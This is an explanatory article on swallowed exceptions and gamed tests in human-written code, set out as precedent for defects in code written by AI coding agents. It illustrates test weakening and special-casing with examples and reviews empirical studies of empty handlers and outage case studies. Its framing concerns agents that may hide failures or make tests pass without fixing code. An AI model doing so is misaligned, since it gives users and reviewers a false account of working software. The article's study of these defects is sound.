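# Swallowed errors and gamed tests: human precedents for defects in model-written code

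## What swallowing an error and gaming a test mean

Most software uses error handling and tests to guard against its own failures. Error-handling code deals with operations that go wrong while the program runs, such as a write to a database that is down. Tests run parts of the program before it reaches users and compare the results with what the programmer expected. Programmers can defeat error handling by swallowing an error, which means catching a failure and hiding it from both the user and the caller, the code that asked for the operation. They can defeat a test by gaming it, which means making it pass without making the software do what the test is there to check.

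Programmers swallowed errors and gamed tests long before language models, AI systems that generate text and code, began to write software. Many of these models now work as coding agents, which edit files, run the tests and repeat until the model marks the task as done. Their training data includes a lot of human code, some of it with empty error handlers, so some of the defects in model-written code may have come from human code. How many depends on what counts as a defect, and the rate also depends on the denominator.

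### How an exception travels

Take an online shop whose Python code includes a function called `save_order`:

```python
def save_order(order):
    database.insert("orders", order)

def checkout(order):
    save_order(order)
    send_confirmation(order)

def handle_request(request):
    try:
        checkout(request.order)
        show("Thank you for your order.")
    except DatabaseError:
        show("We could not save your order. Please try again.")
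```

If the database is down, `database.insert` raises an exception, a signal that an operation failed. The exception stops normal execution until it is caught by a handler, which is an except clause in Python or a catch block in Java and C#. `save_order` has no handler, so the exception passes up to its caller, `checkout`. `checkout` has none either, so it exits before sending the confirmation. The exception then reaches the next caller, `handle_request`, which has a handler for `DatabaseError`, and the customer gets an apology.

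If there had been no handler anywhere in the chain, the program would have stopped with an error message, as the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains. C# is similar. Microsoft's *Exceptions and Exception Handling* says that the runtime goes back through the callers until it finds a suitable catch block, and ends the process if there is none.

Exceptions replaced an older convention in which a function reported failure by returning a special value such as −1. According to Oracle's *Exceptions*, a chapter of the Java language specification, callers too often ignored these values. An exception is harder to ignore because it keeps passing from each function to its caller unless somebody writes code to stop it.

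Java also has a rule for exceptions it calls "checked". If a method (Java's word for a function inside a class) can lead to a checked exception, it must either catch the exception or declare it in its first line, as in `void saveOrder(Order order) throws SQLException`. Otherwise the program will not compile. If the method declares the exception, each of its callers must in turn catch or declare it. Oracle says the rule is meant to reduce the number of exceptions that programs fail to handle properly. The rule exempts "unchecked" exceptions, including those caused by ordinary programming mistakes. Coelho, Rocha and Melo, in *A Catalogue of Java Exception Handling Bad Smells and Refactorings*, give division by zero and an out-of-range list position as examples.

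C# has no checked exceptions. In *The Trouble with Checked Exceptions*, Venners and Eckel (2003) asked Anders Hejlsberg, who led the language's design, why not. He objected first that if a new version of a method can fail in a new way, declaring the new exception breaks existing callers' code. His second objection was that declarations grow too long in large systems. A program that uses four or five subsystems, each with four to ten exceptions, can end up with 40 of them in one declaration. Hejlsberg said programmers then get around the rule by declaring the catch-all `throws Exception` everywhere or by writing empty catch blocks that they intend to fill in later and never do. He was defending his own design and gave no counts. But the mechanism is plausible, because a Java programmer who doesn't know what to do about a failure still has to write something, and an empty catch block compiles.

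Python has no such rule either. The Python Enhancement Proposal that set out a notation for the types of a function's inputs and outputs included no syntax for listing exceptions and recommended putting them in the function's documentation. So an empty handler in Java may exist only because the compiler required a handler, while in Python or C# the author chose to add it. A comparison between people and models therefore has to stay within one language.

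### Four handlers that can hide a failure

Researchers and style guides have names for many bad ways to handle an exception. de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, searched Java and C# projects for 19 of them. Four matter most here, and each fits into `save_order`. The plainest is the empty handler, in which `pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing:

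```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert("orders", order)
    except DatabaseError:
        pass
```

Now `checkout` continues as if the order had been saved. The customer receives a confirmation for an order that does not exist, instead of the apology in `handle_request`.

A generic catch is a handler for every kind of exception, or nearly every kind, instead of the expected ones:

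```python
    except Exception:
        retry_later(order)
```

Retrying later makes sense when a database is down, but this handler also catches the exception raised when a programmer has misspelt `database`. Retrying can't fix that, and the bug looks like an outage. The Python documentation advises programmers to name the exceptions they mean to handle and let unexpected ones propagate. A generic handler can still avoid hiding errors if it records the exception and raises it again. Coelho and colleagues list generic handlers as a fault, but recommend one around a program's outermost function so that the user gets at least some message when something unforeseen happens.

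Some handlers only log, which means that they write a line to a file that maintainers may read later:

```python
    except DatabaseError as err:
        log.error("could not save order: %s", err)
```

Opinions differ on whether a handler that only logs an error swallows it. If an order fails this way, the failure is recorded, but neither the calling code nor the customer gets any sign of it, so here it counts as swallowed. De Pádua and Shang class any handler that only displays or logs information as an anti-pattern. Coelho and colleagues list printing the exception's message as one of the cures for swallowing, and Microsoft considers logging a non-fatal error a proper use of a catch block. Two studies of the same files could therefore report quite different amounts of swallowing.

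The last of the four returns a fallback value, a default in place of the real result. Suppose that `save_order` should return the new order's number:

```python
    try:
        return database.insert("orders", order)
    except DatabaseError:
        return None
```

`None` is Python's null, the value that stands for nothing. Unless `checkout` tests for it, the confirmation will go out for order number "None". Returning `None` brings back the odd return values that exceptions were meant to replace. An empty list is even harder to notice. If the function that looks up a customer's past orders returns an empty list whenever the database is down, a regular customer looks exactly like a new one.

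These categories overlap because "generic" describes what a handler catches, while the other three describe what it does next. For example, `except Exception: pass` is both generic and empty, so adding up the category counts would count it twice.

### When ignoring an error is right

Microsoft's *Best practices for exceptions* argues that a crashed program is more reliable and easier to diagnose than one that carries on in an undefined state. That default works well for orders but poorly for operations the program can do without. Python has a shorthand for the empty handler, `suppress`. Its documentation reserves `suppress` for very specific errors where carrying on silently is known to be right, such as when deleting a temporary file that may already be gone.

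Python's history contains a better test case. When Python loads a source file, it translates the code into a compact form and tries to store the result on disk so that the next start is quicker. This cache is optional, so the program can still run if the write fails. Python 3.2 ignored all such failures. Version 3.3 ignored only two kinds, missing permissions and a file that already existed. Oudkerk (2012) reported that Python now failed on a virtual machine with read-only access to the source directory, because the system signalled a general input/output error instead. Five weeks later Gallagher (2012), in *Python 3.3 fails when starting from read-only FS*, described the interpreter failing at startup because it could not write the cache file.

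Cannon (2012), in *most failures to write byte-compiled file no longer suppressed*, did not see this as a bug. Cannon argued that a write that fails for an unusual reason points to something wrong with the user's set-up, and that Python should not blindly ignore it. The eventual fix, Python's *don't raise an exception if importlib can't write byte-compiled files*, however, catches the general class of operating-system errors, gives up on the write, and leaves a message that appears only in verbose output.

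Swallowing the error is defensible there because the program's results are the same with or without the cache. If the same handler is wrapped around `database.insert`, the shop loses orders. A tool that searches for empty handlers finds identical syntax in both places, so any raw count of them includes some that are harmless.

### Tests, and two ways to game them

An assertion is a statement that some condition must be true. If the condition is false, the assertion raises an exception and the test fails. Here is a test for an order of two books at 12 euros each, with 6 euros for delivery:

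```python
def test_save_order():
    save_order(Order(id=7, items=[12, 12], delivery=6))
    assert database.find(7).total == 30
```

A project's tests make up its test suite. Many projects also have an automated build, a service that assembles the software and runs the suite whenever a contributor opens a pull request. A pull request is a set of changes offered for review before anyone merges it into the main code. If a test fails, the project's rules often block the merge.

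Suppose that `save_order` also works out the total, and that it leaves out the delivery charge. It stores 24, and the build fails. The honest remedy is to add the missing 6 euros. A programmer in search of a quicker one can weaken the test. Deleting it is one way. Another is to disable it, keeping it in the code but marking it as skipped or turning it into a comment so that it does not run. Or the programmer can loosen it, so that it accepts results it used to reject:

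```python
    assert database.find(7).total > 0
```

This version passes with 24. It would also pass with 1.

The alternative, called special-casing, is to leave the test alone and write code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the general problem.

```python
def save_order(order):
    order.total = sum(order.items)
    if order.id == 7:
        order.total = 30
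    database.insert("orders", order)
```

The build passes, but every customer except the one in the test gets free delivery. A weakened test at least shows up in the history of the test files, and most test tools list skipped tests in their output. Special-casing is in the product's own code and leaves the test suite intact, so people discover it only when they read the function or try a different order.

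So weakening a test is easier to find than special-casing, but harder to judge. If the shop has made delivery free, 24 is the right total and the test has to change. Developers also skip flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A count of edited or disabled tests will therefore include a lot of ordinary maintenance. Special-casing has fewer innocent explanations, because a shop has no reason to write a pricing rule for order number 7 alone.

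Swallowing an error can have the same effect as gaming a test, even if no one intended it. Some tests don't check the result and fail only if the function raises an exception. If `save_order` catches database errors in an empty handler, such a test passes even when the database is switched off.

### Shared, amplified and new defects

A *shared* defect occurs at similar rates in comparable human-written and model-written code. An *amplified* defect has a human precedent but occurs at a higher rate in comparable model-written code. Code is comparable if it is in the same language and does similar work. Otherwise, a difference in rates may come from the task rather than the author. A *new* defect has no documented counterpart in ordinary human development. This label is always provisional, because one well-documented human case is enough to remove it.

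Models write empty handlers about as often as people do. This is consistent with models imitating the empty handlers in the human code they train on, but does not prove it. The Java compiler requires a handler whether a model or a person writes the code, and an empty one takes either the least effort. The rates could also match because two opposite influences cancel out, such as a training method that encourages swallowing errors and an instruction that discourages it. To show imitation directly, a researcher would have to change the human code in the training data and see whether the model's error handling changed with it.

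Rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose people and a model each write 100 files. In both sets, 10% of the handlers are empty, but the model's files contain twice as many handlers. The two sets then have the same rate of empty handlers per handler, but the model's rate per file is twice as high.

| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 100 |
| Handlers | 200 | 400 |
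| Empty handlers | 20 | 40 |
| Share of handlers that are empty | 10% | 10% |
| Empty handlers per file | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The defect is shared when measured per handler, since the model and human authors swallow errors at the same rate, but it is amplified by a factor of two when measured per file. The rate per handler describes what an author does when writing a handler. The number per file is closer to what matters to a maintainer, who has 40 places where a failure can go unreported instead of 20. If the model's files are also twice as long, the rates per line are equal.

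The choice also affects odds ratios, which many studies report. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds that a handler is empty are 1 to 9 in both sets, so the odds ratio is 1. If we count files instead, and no file has more than one empty handler, the odds that a file contains one are 20 to 80 for the people and 40 to 60 for the model, which makes the odds ratio about 2.7.

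## How often human-written code swallows errors

*Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions* (Kery, Le Goues and Myers, 2016), the largest count of Java error handlers, covers 12,254,679 catch blocks from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these blocks, 12.4% were empty, about 10% only printed the exception, and at least 10% only wrote to a log. Java's generic type, `Exception`, made up 26% of all the exceptions that the blocks caught.

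In smaller studies, 2% to 40% of handlers are empty, depending on the project. For Python, the available figures are large counts of warnings, with no rate per handler.

### Java across GitHub

Boa, the research tool used for the count, stores each Java file as a tree of labelled statements, so a query can find every catch block and list its contents. Kery and colleagues called a block empty if it contained no statements. Boa's trees leave out comments, so a block containing only a comment on why the error doesn't matter also counted as empty.

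They excluded test classes, which contained another 4 million try blocks with their handlers. A test may reasonably catch any exception, or do nothing except report the failure, so including tests would have mixed two uses of the same syntax. The exclusion matters for any comparison with model-written code, because a pull request often changes tests and product code together.

The print and log categories are cruder because a query identified them by looking for the word "print" or "log" in the names of the methods that a block called. The two groups can overlap, since a programmer can set up some print methods to write to a log, so Kery and colleagues treated their log figure as a minimum. A further 5% of blocks contained only a return statement. Half of all the values that catch blocks returned were `false` or `null`, which a caller can mistake for a real answer.

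Empty, print-only, log-only and return-only catch blocks don't repair anything or raise the exception again. Together they make up about 37% of the total if no block is in two groups, or about 27% if the print-only and log-only groups overlap fully. The 26% for generic catches overlaps with all of these groups.

Kery and colleagues also read 50 of the generic handlers to see what they were for. The most common situation was a call to a web server or a database, where the programmer wanted one handler for every possible failure. Other generic handlers came last in a series of catch blocks, to catch whatever the earlier ones had missed. In many of the rest, the code guarded against one particular failure, and a specific exception would probably have been enough. Since 2011 Java has let programmers list several exception types in one catch block, which removes one reason for catching `Exception`,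 but only 0.2% of catch blocks did so.

The twelve million catch blocks were not all written independently. Kery and colleagues compared pairs of handlers by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Two handlers from different projects were 7% alike on average, two from the same project 18%, and two from the same file 65%. Some of this similarity is natural, because the code in one file tends to meet the same failures. But it also suggests a lot of copying, and a careless empty block copied ten times appears ten times in the totals. The sample also comes from GitHub, which holds everything from major open-source systems to student homework, and each catch block counts the same.

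Two other groups published Java counts in the same year, also using Boa. *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?* (Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2016) searched 274,000 projects for five bad practices. Generic handlers were the most common, followed by ignored exceptions, a category that covered empty catch blocks and empty finally blocks (which run whether or not an exception occurs). The researchers sorted developers into five levels of experience by how many changes they had committed. Developers at every level used the bad practices, and experts ranked highest for most of them. This suggests that experience alone doesn't stop developers from using these practices. It doesn't show that experts write worse handlers, because they had by definition committed more code.

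Nakshatri, Hegde and Thandra reported worse numbers. According to Wilson's review of their paper in *Java Exception Handling* (2016), logging was the most common response to an exception, 20% of catch blocks did nothing, and 84% of programmers caught `Exception` or the broader `Throwable` instead of anything more specific. Their data came from GitHub and SourceForge, an older hosting site, according to Java Code Geeks, a site for Java programmers.

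The 84% and 26% figures for generic catches probably measure different things, since they are far apart and both samples come largely from GitHub. Wilson's wording suggests that the 84% is a share of programmers, so someone who mostly writes specific handlers might still count after catching `Exception` once. The 26% has a clear denominator and is safer to use for comparison. The gap between 12.4% and 20% for empty handlers is smaller, and the extra SourceForge code or a different treatment of tests might explain it.

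### From one project to the next

An average over GitHub doesn't show how much projects differ. The 16 projects that de Pádua and Shang searched were all popular and had several contributors each, but the share of catch blocks that were empty ranged from 2.6% in Hadoop YARN, which divides work among clusters of computers, to 31.2% in Eclipse JDT Core, the Java compiler inside the Eclipse editor.

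Eclipse JDT Core contains about 517 of the roughly 1,017 empty handlers that De Pádua and Shang's percentages imply for their nine Java projects. Across all nine, 10.8% of handlers are empty, not far from the 12.4% for GitHub as a whole. Without Eclipse JDT Core, the rate is 6.4%.

The share of empty catch blocks varies just as much in other samples. Monperrus, Germain de Montauzan and colleagues (2014), in *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, found empty catch blocks in all 32 Java packages they studied. They too found a high share in Eclipse JDT Core, where 30% of catch blocks were empty, compared with 13% in the web server Tomcat. They also cite two older studies. One found that 2% to 26% of catch blocks were empty in Java's standard library and six closed-source applications, so the practice is not limited to open-source volunteers. The other found 5% to 40% in five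 applications.

With a spread this wide, a difference of a few percentage points between human-written and model-written code could easily come from the choice of projects. A convincing comparison needs to cover many projects or compare code that people and models wrote in the same projects.

### Java against C#

De Pádua and Shang's sample includes projects in a language with checked exceptions and in one without. The table compares the median project in each language, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

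| Share of catch blocks that | Java, nine projects | C#, seven projects |
|---|---|---|
| are empty | 4.9% (2.6–31.2%) | 10.6% (6.7–23.1%) |
| only display or log something | 7.8% (5.0–10.0%) | 13.4% (10.0–30.8%) |
| contain `return null` | 4.2% (1.4–11.2%) | 7.0% (0–19.6%) |
| catch a generic exception | 17.6% (2.2–33.8%) | 76.2% (45.8–90.6%) |

The clearest difference is in the last row. About three quarters of the handlers in a typical C# project are generic, and every C# project has a larger share of them than any Java project. De Pádua and Shang suggest that Java's checked exceptions and editors together explain the difference. When a Java programmer adds a call that reads a file, the compiler requires the code to handle or declare `IOException`, and the editor offers to insert the handler or declaration, so it is easy to use the specific exception. C# has no such rule, so a programmer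 who wants to catch the right exception has to find out what it is, whereas catching `Exception` works without knowing.

Finding out which exceptions code can throw also takes more work in C# than in Java. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017), a second paper on the same 16 projects, traced which exceptions could reach each try block. The median was two kinds in Java and four in C#, and more than a third of the C# blocks had six or more. Library documentation covered 93% of the unchecked exceptions in the Java code but 71% of the exceptions in the C# code.

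Some of the generic handlers in C# may also be in the right place. Cabral (2009), in *A Transactional Model For Automatic Exception Handling*, measured how far exceptions travel before a handler stops them. In Java, nearly 80% went up only one level, to the immediate caller. In .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages, they could go up as many as seventeen levels. A handler that far up can receive almost any failure from the code beneath it, and Coelho and colleagues recommend a generic handler in the program's outermost function. A raw count doesn't distinguish a generic handler there from one wrapped around a single database call.

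The first row of the table is more surprising, because Java's median rate of empty handlers is less than half that of C#. Hejlsberg had argued that checked exceptions drive programmers to write empty catch blocks just to satisfy the compiler, which should give Java the higher rate.

Cabral had already seen the same order in different programs. The thesis includes a field study, first published with Paulo Marques in 2007, of 16 Java and 16 .NET programs. The researchers read the handlers themselves, but only a tenth of the handler code in the two largest programs, JBoss and Eclipse. They sorted what each handler did into categories such as logging, returning, throwing another exception or doing nothing. Empty handlers were less common in Java than in .NET, and in .NET server programs they were the most common kind. Across the four types of .NET program, between 60% and 75% of the actions were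 doing nothing, logging, or switching to an alternative set-up. One handler can perform several actions, so these figures don't compare directly with a percentage of catch blocks. The .NET programs also had far fewer try blocks (1,565, of which 450 had a catch block) than the Java programs (17,024, of which 9,402 had one).

Cabral concluded that checked exceptions have little or no influence on whether programmers leave a handler empty. This holds only for the rate per handler, which doesn't reflect that checked exceptions make programmers write more handlers. In de Pádua and Shang's sample, the Java projects have about six catch blocks per thousand lines of code and the C# projects about one. C# has the higher rate of empty handlers per catch block, but Java has more per line of code, with roughly 64 per 100,000 lines compared with 15 in C#. Leaving out Eclipse JDT Core lowers the Java figure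 to 42, still nearly three times the C# figure.

The data therefore support Hejlsberg's argument poorly when measured per handler and rather better when measured per line of code. A Java programmer is less likely than a C# programmer to leave any given handler empty but has many more handlers to write. The comparison can't prove that the compiler is responsible, because the projects differ in other ways. For example, a search platform and a screenshot tool can fail in different ways. But the second paper did find one sign that the compiler has an effect. Handlers with a "TODO" note were more common in Java, as were handlers that threw a new exception in place of the old one. De Pádua and Shang suspect that programmers who don't know how to deal with a checked exception write such handlers to get the program to compile.

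### Handlers that came from the editor

Part of what looks like a human habit came from a tool. Suppose that a Java programmer writes `database.insert("orders", order)` and the compiler complains about an unhandled `SQLException`. Eclipse offers to surround the line with a handler. If the programmer accepts, the result looks like this:

```java
try {
    database.insert("orders", order);
} catch (SQLException e) {
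    // TODO Auto-generated catch block
    e.printStackTrace();
}
```

The last call prints the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the exception occurred. This helps a programmer watching the program's output, but the code still swallows the error. The code compiles, so the comment is the programmer's only reminder to come back to it.

Kery and colleagues point out that this is the same pattern as the 10% of catch blocks that only print. They offer two compatible explanations. The programmers may have been at an early stage, when printing to the screen is enough, or they may have left the editor's default in place. The "TODO" comment would have helped to identify untouched defaults, but Boa had discarded the comments.

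In each of the nine well-known Java projects that de Pádua and Shang studied, at most about 10% of handlers only display or log something. Across GitHub, print-only handlers alone make up about that share, before adding the log-only ones. The difference may arise because established projects replace the editor's handlers before release while beginners and abandoned projects leave them in, or because experienced teams write fewer such handlers in the first place.

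The editor's template can't explain the empty handlers, because it contains a print statement. Somebody must have deleted that line or written the empty block by hand. The 12.4% for empty handlers is therefore better evidence of programmers' choices than the 10% for print-only handlers, which partly measures how often programmers accept what the editor offers. The public Java code used to train a language model will include a great many of these templates, with no sign of which ones a person had thought about.

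### The thinner record for Python

Most studies of exception handling are about Java, and there is much less evidence on Python. The broadest comes from *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, by Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021). They downloaded nearly everything in the Python Package Index, the public library from which Python programmers install other people's code, and ran a security scanner called Bandit over 197,726 packages. Bandit raised 749,864 warnings, and about 46% of packages had at least one.

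One of the Bandit scanner's checks looks for exception handlers that are both generic and empty, such as `except Exception: pass`. *try_except_pass*, by the scanner's developers at OpenStack, treats these handlers as a security matter because an unusual number of errors can be a sign that someone is attacking a service, and nobody sees that sign if the code discards the errors. It recommends at least logging them.

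Ruohonen and colleagues found that warnings for this pattern were among the most common in the whole index. The package with the most warnings, PyGGI, had 2,589, all for this pattern. Bandit rates the pattern low in severity, and the researchers say that without further checking it may be more a sign of poor style than a security flaw.

The scan shows that the pattern is common in Python, but its results can't be compared with the Java percentages. The researchers counted packages, files and lines but not except clauses, so the share of clauses that fit the pattern is unknown. The scan also included test code, which Kery and colleagues left out. Bandit's check is narrower than an ordinary count of empty handlers because it skips those that name a specific exception, such as `except DatabaseError: pass`, although they hide failures too.

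*Exception Miner* (Souza, Alves and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent tool that covers several languages. The researchers ran it on 11 open-source projects, each written in at least two of Java, Python and TypeScript. It flagged 4,859 faults in the Java code and 924 in the Python code, and the researchers concluded that such faults occur up to four times more often in Java. But these too are raw totals, not adjusted for how much code or how many handlers each language contributed, and the tool looks for a different list of faults in each language. Only one project, the data-transfer platform Airbyte, had large numbers in both Java (1,658) and Python (760).

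Of the Java faults, 2,286 were swallowed exceptions. Souza and colleagues define swallowing as doing nothing or logging too little, but their separate category of destructive wrapping also includes logging without enough detail. A handler with a poor log message fits both definitions, so 2,286 is not a reliable count of empty handlers, even in Java.

Python therefore has no human figure equivalent to Java's 12.4%, and the Java figure can't be used instead because Python lacks checked exceptions. To find out whether models swallow more errors than people do in Python, a researcher has to count both human and model handlers in the same study, with the same tool.

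### How many are justified

All these counts treat an empty handler as a fault, but Monperrus and colleagues argue that many are good design. They checked 32 Java packages against well-known rules for handling exceptions, including "empty catch blocks are bad" and "do not catch generic exceptions". Every package broke these two rules, some of them hundreds of times. The researchers then looked through dozens of the empty handlers and found several uses they considered proper.

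One is to fall back on a default. Translated into Python, their example looks like this:

```python
port = 8080
try:
    port = read_port_from_config()
except Exception:
    pass
open_socket(port)
```

One use of swallowing errors is to fall back on a default. If the program can't read its configuration file, for example, it accepts connections on port 8080. Another use is to try several methods in turn and keep the best result that works. Cabral found much the same in .NET, where programmers wrote code that tried alternative ways of doing an operation, silently moving to the next when one failed. A third use is to keep one failure from stopping everything else. In Eclipse, for instance, an empty handler lets a background sorting loop continue after an error.

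Counting empty catch blocks can exaggerate how often code swallows errors. In Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript inside Java, one function looks up a class by name and returns `null` if it can't load the class. Four different exceptions can signal that failure, and the function has an empty catch block for each. The count is therefore four faults for one decision. It would have been one if the programmer had been less careful and used a single generic catch instead of naming each exception.

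A generic handler can be justified. One Tomcat method wraps its whole body in a try block, catches `Exception`, and throws a `JasperException` containing the original exception. Callers then have to handle only one exception type, and the failure still reaches them. About 20% of Tomcat's catch blocks catch `Exception`. A count of generic handlers includes methods like this one, even though they swallow nothing.

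Monperrus and colleagues also argue that catching `Exception` or `Throwable` must sometimes be right because so many experts do it. All 32 packages catch `Exception` at least once and 25 catch `Throwable`, and the packages include respected projects whose developers review each other's work. It is easy to accept that the practice is sometimes right, but experts also do things out of habit, and the results on experience from Asaduzzaman and colleagues give little reason to assume that a practice is sound because experienced programmers follow it.

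The examples are also less clear-cut than they look. Falling back to port 8080 is sensible if there is no configuration file. If the file exists but contains a typing error, the program starts on the wrong port without reporting the error, and an administrator may spend an afternoon finding out why. Cannon drew the same distinction for Python's cache files, but an empty generic handler treats both cases the same way.

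Kery and colleagues accept that empty and generic handlers are sometimes reasonable, but they doubt that this explains the high rates they found. They have some evidence for that doubt in the case of generic handlers, since many of the 50 handlers they read could probably have named a specific exception. They did not examine empty handlers in the same way. Monperrus and colleagues did, but they were looking for good uses and did not report what share of the sample was justified, so neither group measured how many empty handlers are harmless.

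Comments give a rough indication of whether programmers left handlers empty on purpose. Joshua Bloch's *Effective Java*, a standard guide to the language, advises against ignoring exceptions but says it may be acceptable when a comment explains why. Monperrus and colleagues counted how many empty handlers had a comment. In iText, a library for producing PDF files, 43 of 118 did. In Eclipse JDT Core, which had the highest rate of empty handlers in both samples, all 423 did, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for that rate. However, a comment shows only that somebody noticed the empty block, not that leaving it empty was right. For example, the comment in Eclipse's sorting loop reads "ignore".

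If many empty handlers were oversights, we might expect maintainers to remove them over time. Researchers who followed several Java programs across releases reported in 2017 that the percentage of empty handlers fell in most of them. They also noticed that an empty handler often gained a comment but no code, which doesn't change what the program does when the operation fails. The share in Eclipse JDT Core seems not to have fallen. It was 30% in the version that Monperrus and colleagues examined and 31% in the August 2016 version that de Pádua and Shang used.

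## What failure reports and bug records say about swallowed errors

Researchers have traced recorded failures to the code responsible to learn how much harm swallowed errors do, which counting them doesn't show. The results seem to conflict. Wrong error handling caused 92% of the worst failures in a sample from distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines. Empty handlers caused only 2 of 220 exception-related bugs in the records of Eclipse and Tomcat.

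The figures are compatible because wrong error handling covers much more than empty handlers, and a handler that almost never matters can still cause a disaster when it does. Swallowed errors are also hard to find in bug records because they leave little evidence.

### Tracing outages back to a handler

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five systems. Three are databases (Cassandra, HBase and Redis), and the others are the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) and Hadoop MapReduce, which splits large computations across a cluster of machines. The researchers chose the failures at random from severe ones that users had reported since 2010. They read the discussion, logs, code and patch for each failure, and reproduced 73 of them.

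They called 48 of the failures catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system. In 44 of these (92%), the software had detected and signalled a problem that need not have been fatal, but the code that handled the signal was wrong. Only 25% of the other 150 failures involved wrong error handling.

Part of this gap exists because designers build such systems to replace a failed machine and keep running. One fault usually brings down the whole system only if the recovery code also fails, so catastrophic failures nearly always involve an error handler. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system that found a much smaller gap, with faulty error recovery causing 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu and colleagues attribute 31% of severe incidents in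 Microsoft's Azure cloud to error-handling faults. The 92% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary software.

It also says little about swallowing in particular, as the breakdown shows.

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| A generic handler shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a "TODO" note | 2% |
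| Other faulty handling that running the handler once in a test would have exposed | 23% |
| Complex faults in the handling | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

Yuan and colleagues call the first three rows trivial mistakes, because a reviewer could spot them without knowing the system. Together they account for 35% of the catastrophic failures. Swallowed errors make up the first and third rows, or about 13 of the 48 failures.

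The second row shows the opposite fault, an overreaction. In HDFS, each storage machine registers with a central server. A handler was supposed to shut down any storage machine running the wrong software version, but it caught `Throwable`, Java's broadest exception type. When a glitch in the central server raised a different exception, every storage machine shut down.

One of the swallowed errors lost data in HBase, which splits a table section in two when it grows too large. In this case, HBase removed the old section's entry from its index, and then the file system failed and the split raised an exception. The handler only logged "split failed", which left the table with neither the old section nor the new ones. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler try again.

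In all but one of the cases in the first row, the developers had logged the error. This bears on the disagreement over whether a handler that only logs an error swallows it. If Yuan and colleagues had counted only empty handlers, the 25% would have fallen almost to zero, although the damage was the same.

### A job that hung while the screen showed it running

The "TODO" failure happened in MapReduce and involved two programs. The resource manager shares out the cluster's machines among jobs. Each job also has its own application master, which regularly contacts the resource manager to ask for machines. The failure went like this:

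1. A user starts a job, and its application master registers with the resource manager.
2. The resource manager goes down and restarts. It had kept its list of jobs in memory, so the list is now empty.
3. The application master asks for machines. The resource manager can't find the job in its list, so it logs an error and sends a reply telling the application master to restart.
4. The application master receives the reply and runs this code:

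```java
if (response.getReboot()) {
    // TODO
    LOG.info("Event from RM: shutting down Application Master");
}
```

5. The message announces a shutdown, but no code carries it out. The application master continues, asks for machines again and gets the same reply, over and over.

The user interface still showed the job as running, according to Apache's original bug report, *User jobs are getting hanged if the Resource manager process goes down*. Apache rated the bug a "Blocker". One user described having to log in to each of a cluster's 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes. The fix replaced the "TODO" with code that reports an internal error for the job and throws an exception, so the job stops and the user can see that it failed.

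Yuan and colleagues print a simplified version of this code as a catch block. But the patch in their *MAPREDUCE-3186 Report*, a diagnosis from the published data set, shows that the original code was an `if` statement that read a flag in the reply. The code received the failure as a return value rather than an exception, so a tool that inspects only catch blocks would miss this bug.

### What a simple checker found in working code

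Yuan and colleagues turned the trivial mistakes into a tool called Aspirator, which scans compiled Java programs. It has three rules, and gives a warning if a handler:

- is empty or only logs the error;
- catches a generic exception that could stand for several different failures, and then shuts the program down;
- contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" note.

To allow for harmless uses, Aspirator accepts an empty handler if the code just after it checks whether the operation worked. The researchers also set it to skip missing-file exceptions and errors that occur while a program is closing down.

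They estimated that fixing what Aspirator flags would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. That estimate is biased in the tool's favor, because the researchers had derived its rules from the same failures. For a fairer test, they ran it on code they had not used to write the rules, the current versions of nine systems with 36,745 handlers in total. They judged 121 of the warnings to be bugs, 379 to be bad practices whose effects they couldn't determine, and 115 to be false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70, rejected 17 and didn't respond to the rest. Having 143 fixed or confirmed is impressive because most of these projects already ran other bug-finding tools on every change.

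One of the bugs was in HBase code that builds a time range from a given moment to the next one. The exception handler contained only a comment saying that the exception would never happen. But if the starting time is the largest number the format can store, adding 1 to get the next moment makes it wrap round to a negative number. The range then ends before it begins, and the code that builds it throws an exception. Swallowing this exception could have lost data, and the developers fixed the handler.

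A bug like this can remain in a working system for years, because the handler runs only when something else goes wrong. In *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Chen and Dou (2019) found that 54% of the exception bugs they studied needed a trigger such as a network error. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 77% of failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order. Once the researchers knew the events, however, they judged that small automated tests could reproduce 77% of the sampled failures.

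It is less clear whether projects with fewer bad handlers have fewer catastrophic failures. Cassandra had the lowest rate of bugs per handler (2 in 4,365), and only 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic. But Cassandra also has no central machine whose loss could stop the rest, which may explain the low number just as well. HDFS had a higher rate of bugs than HBase (24 in 2,652 handlers against 16 in 4,995) but far fewer catastrophic failures (9 of 41 against 21 of 41).

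### Bug records in Eclipse and Tomcat

Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik (2015), in *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs*, studied bugs of every severity. They searched the bug trackers of Tomcat and of two parts of Eclipse's Java tools for words such as "catch" and "throw", then read the 2,519 reports that matched. They kept a bug only if exception handling had caused it. They excluded a division by zero that ended in an exception, for example, because the mistake was in the arithmetic. This left 92 Eclipse bugs (0.35% of those on record) and 128 Tomcat bugs (1.87%).

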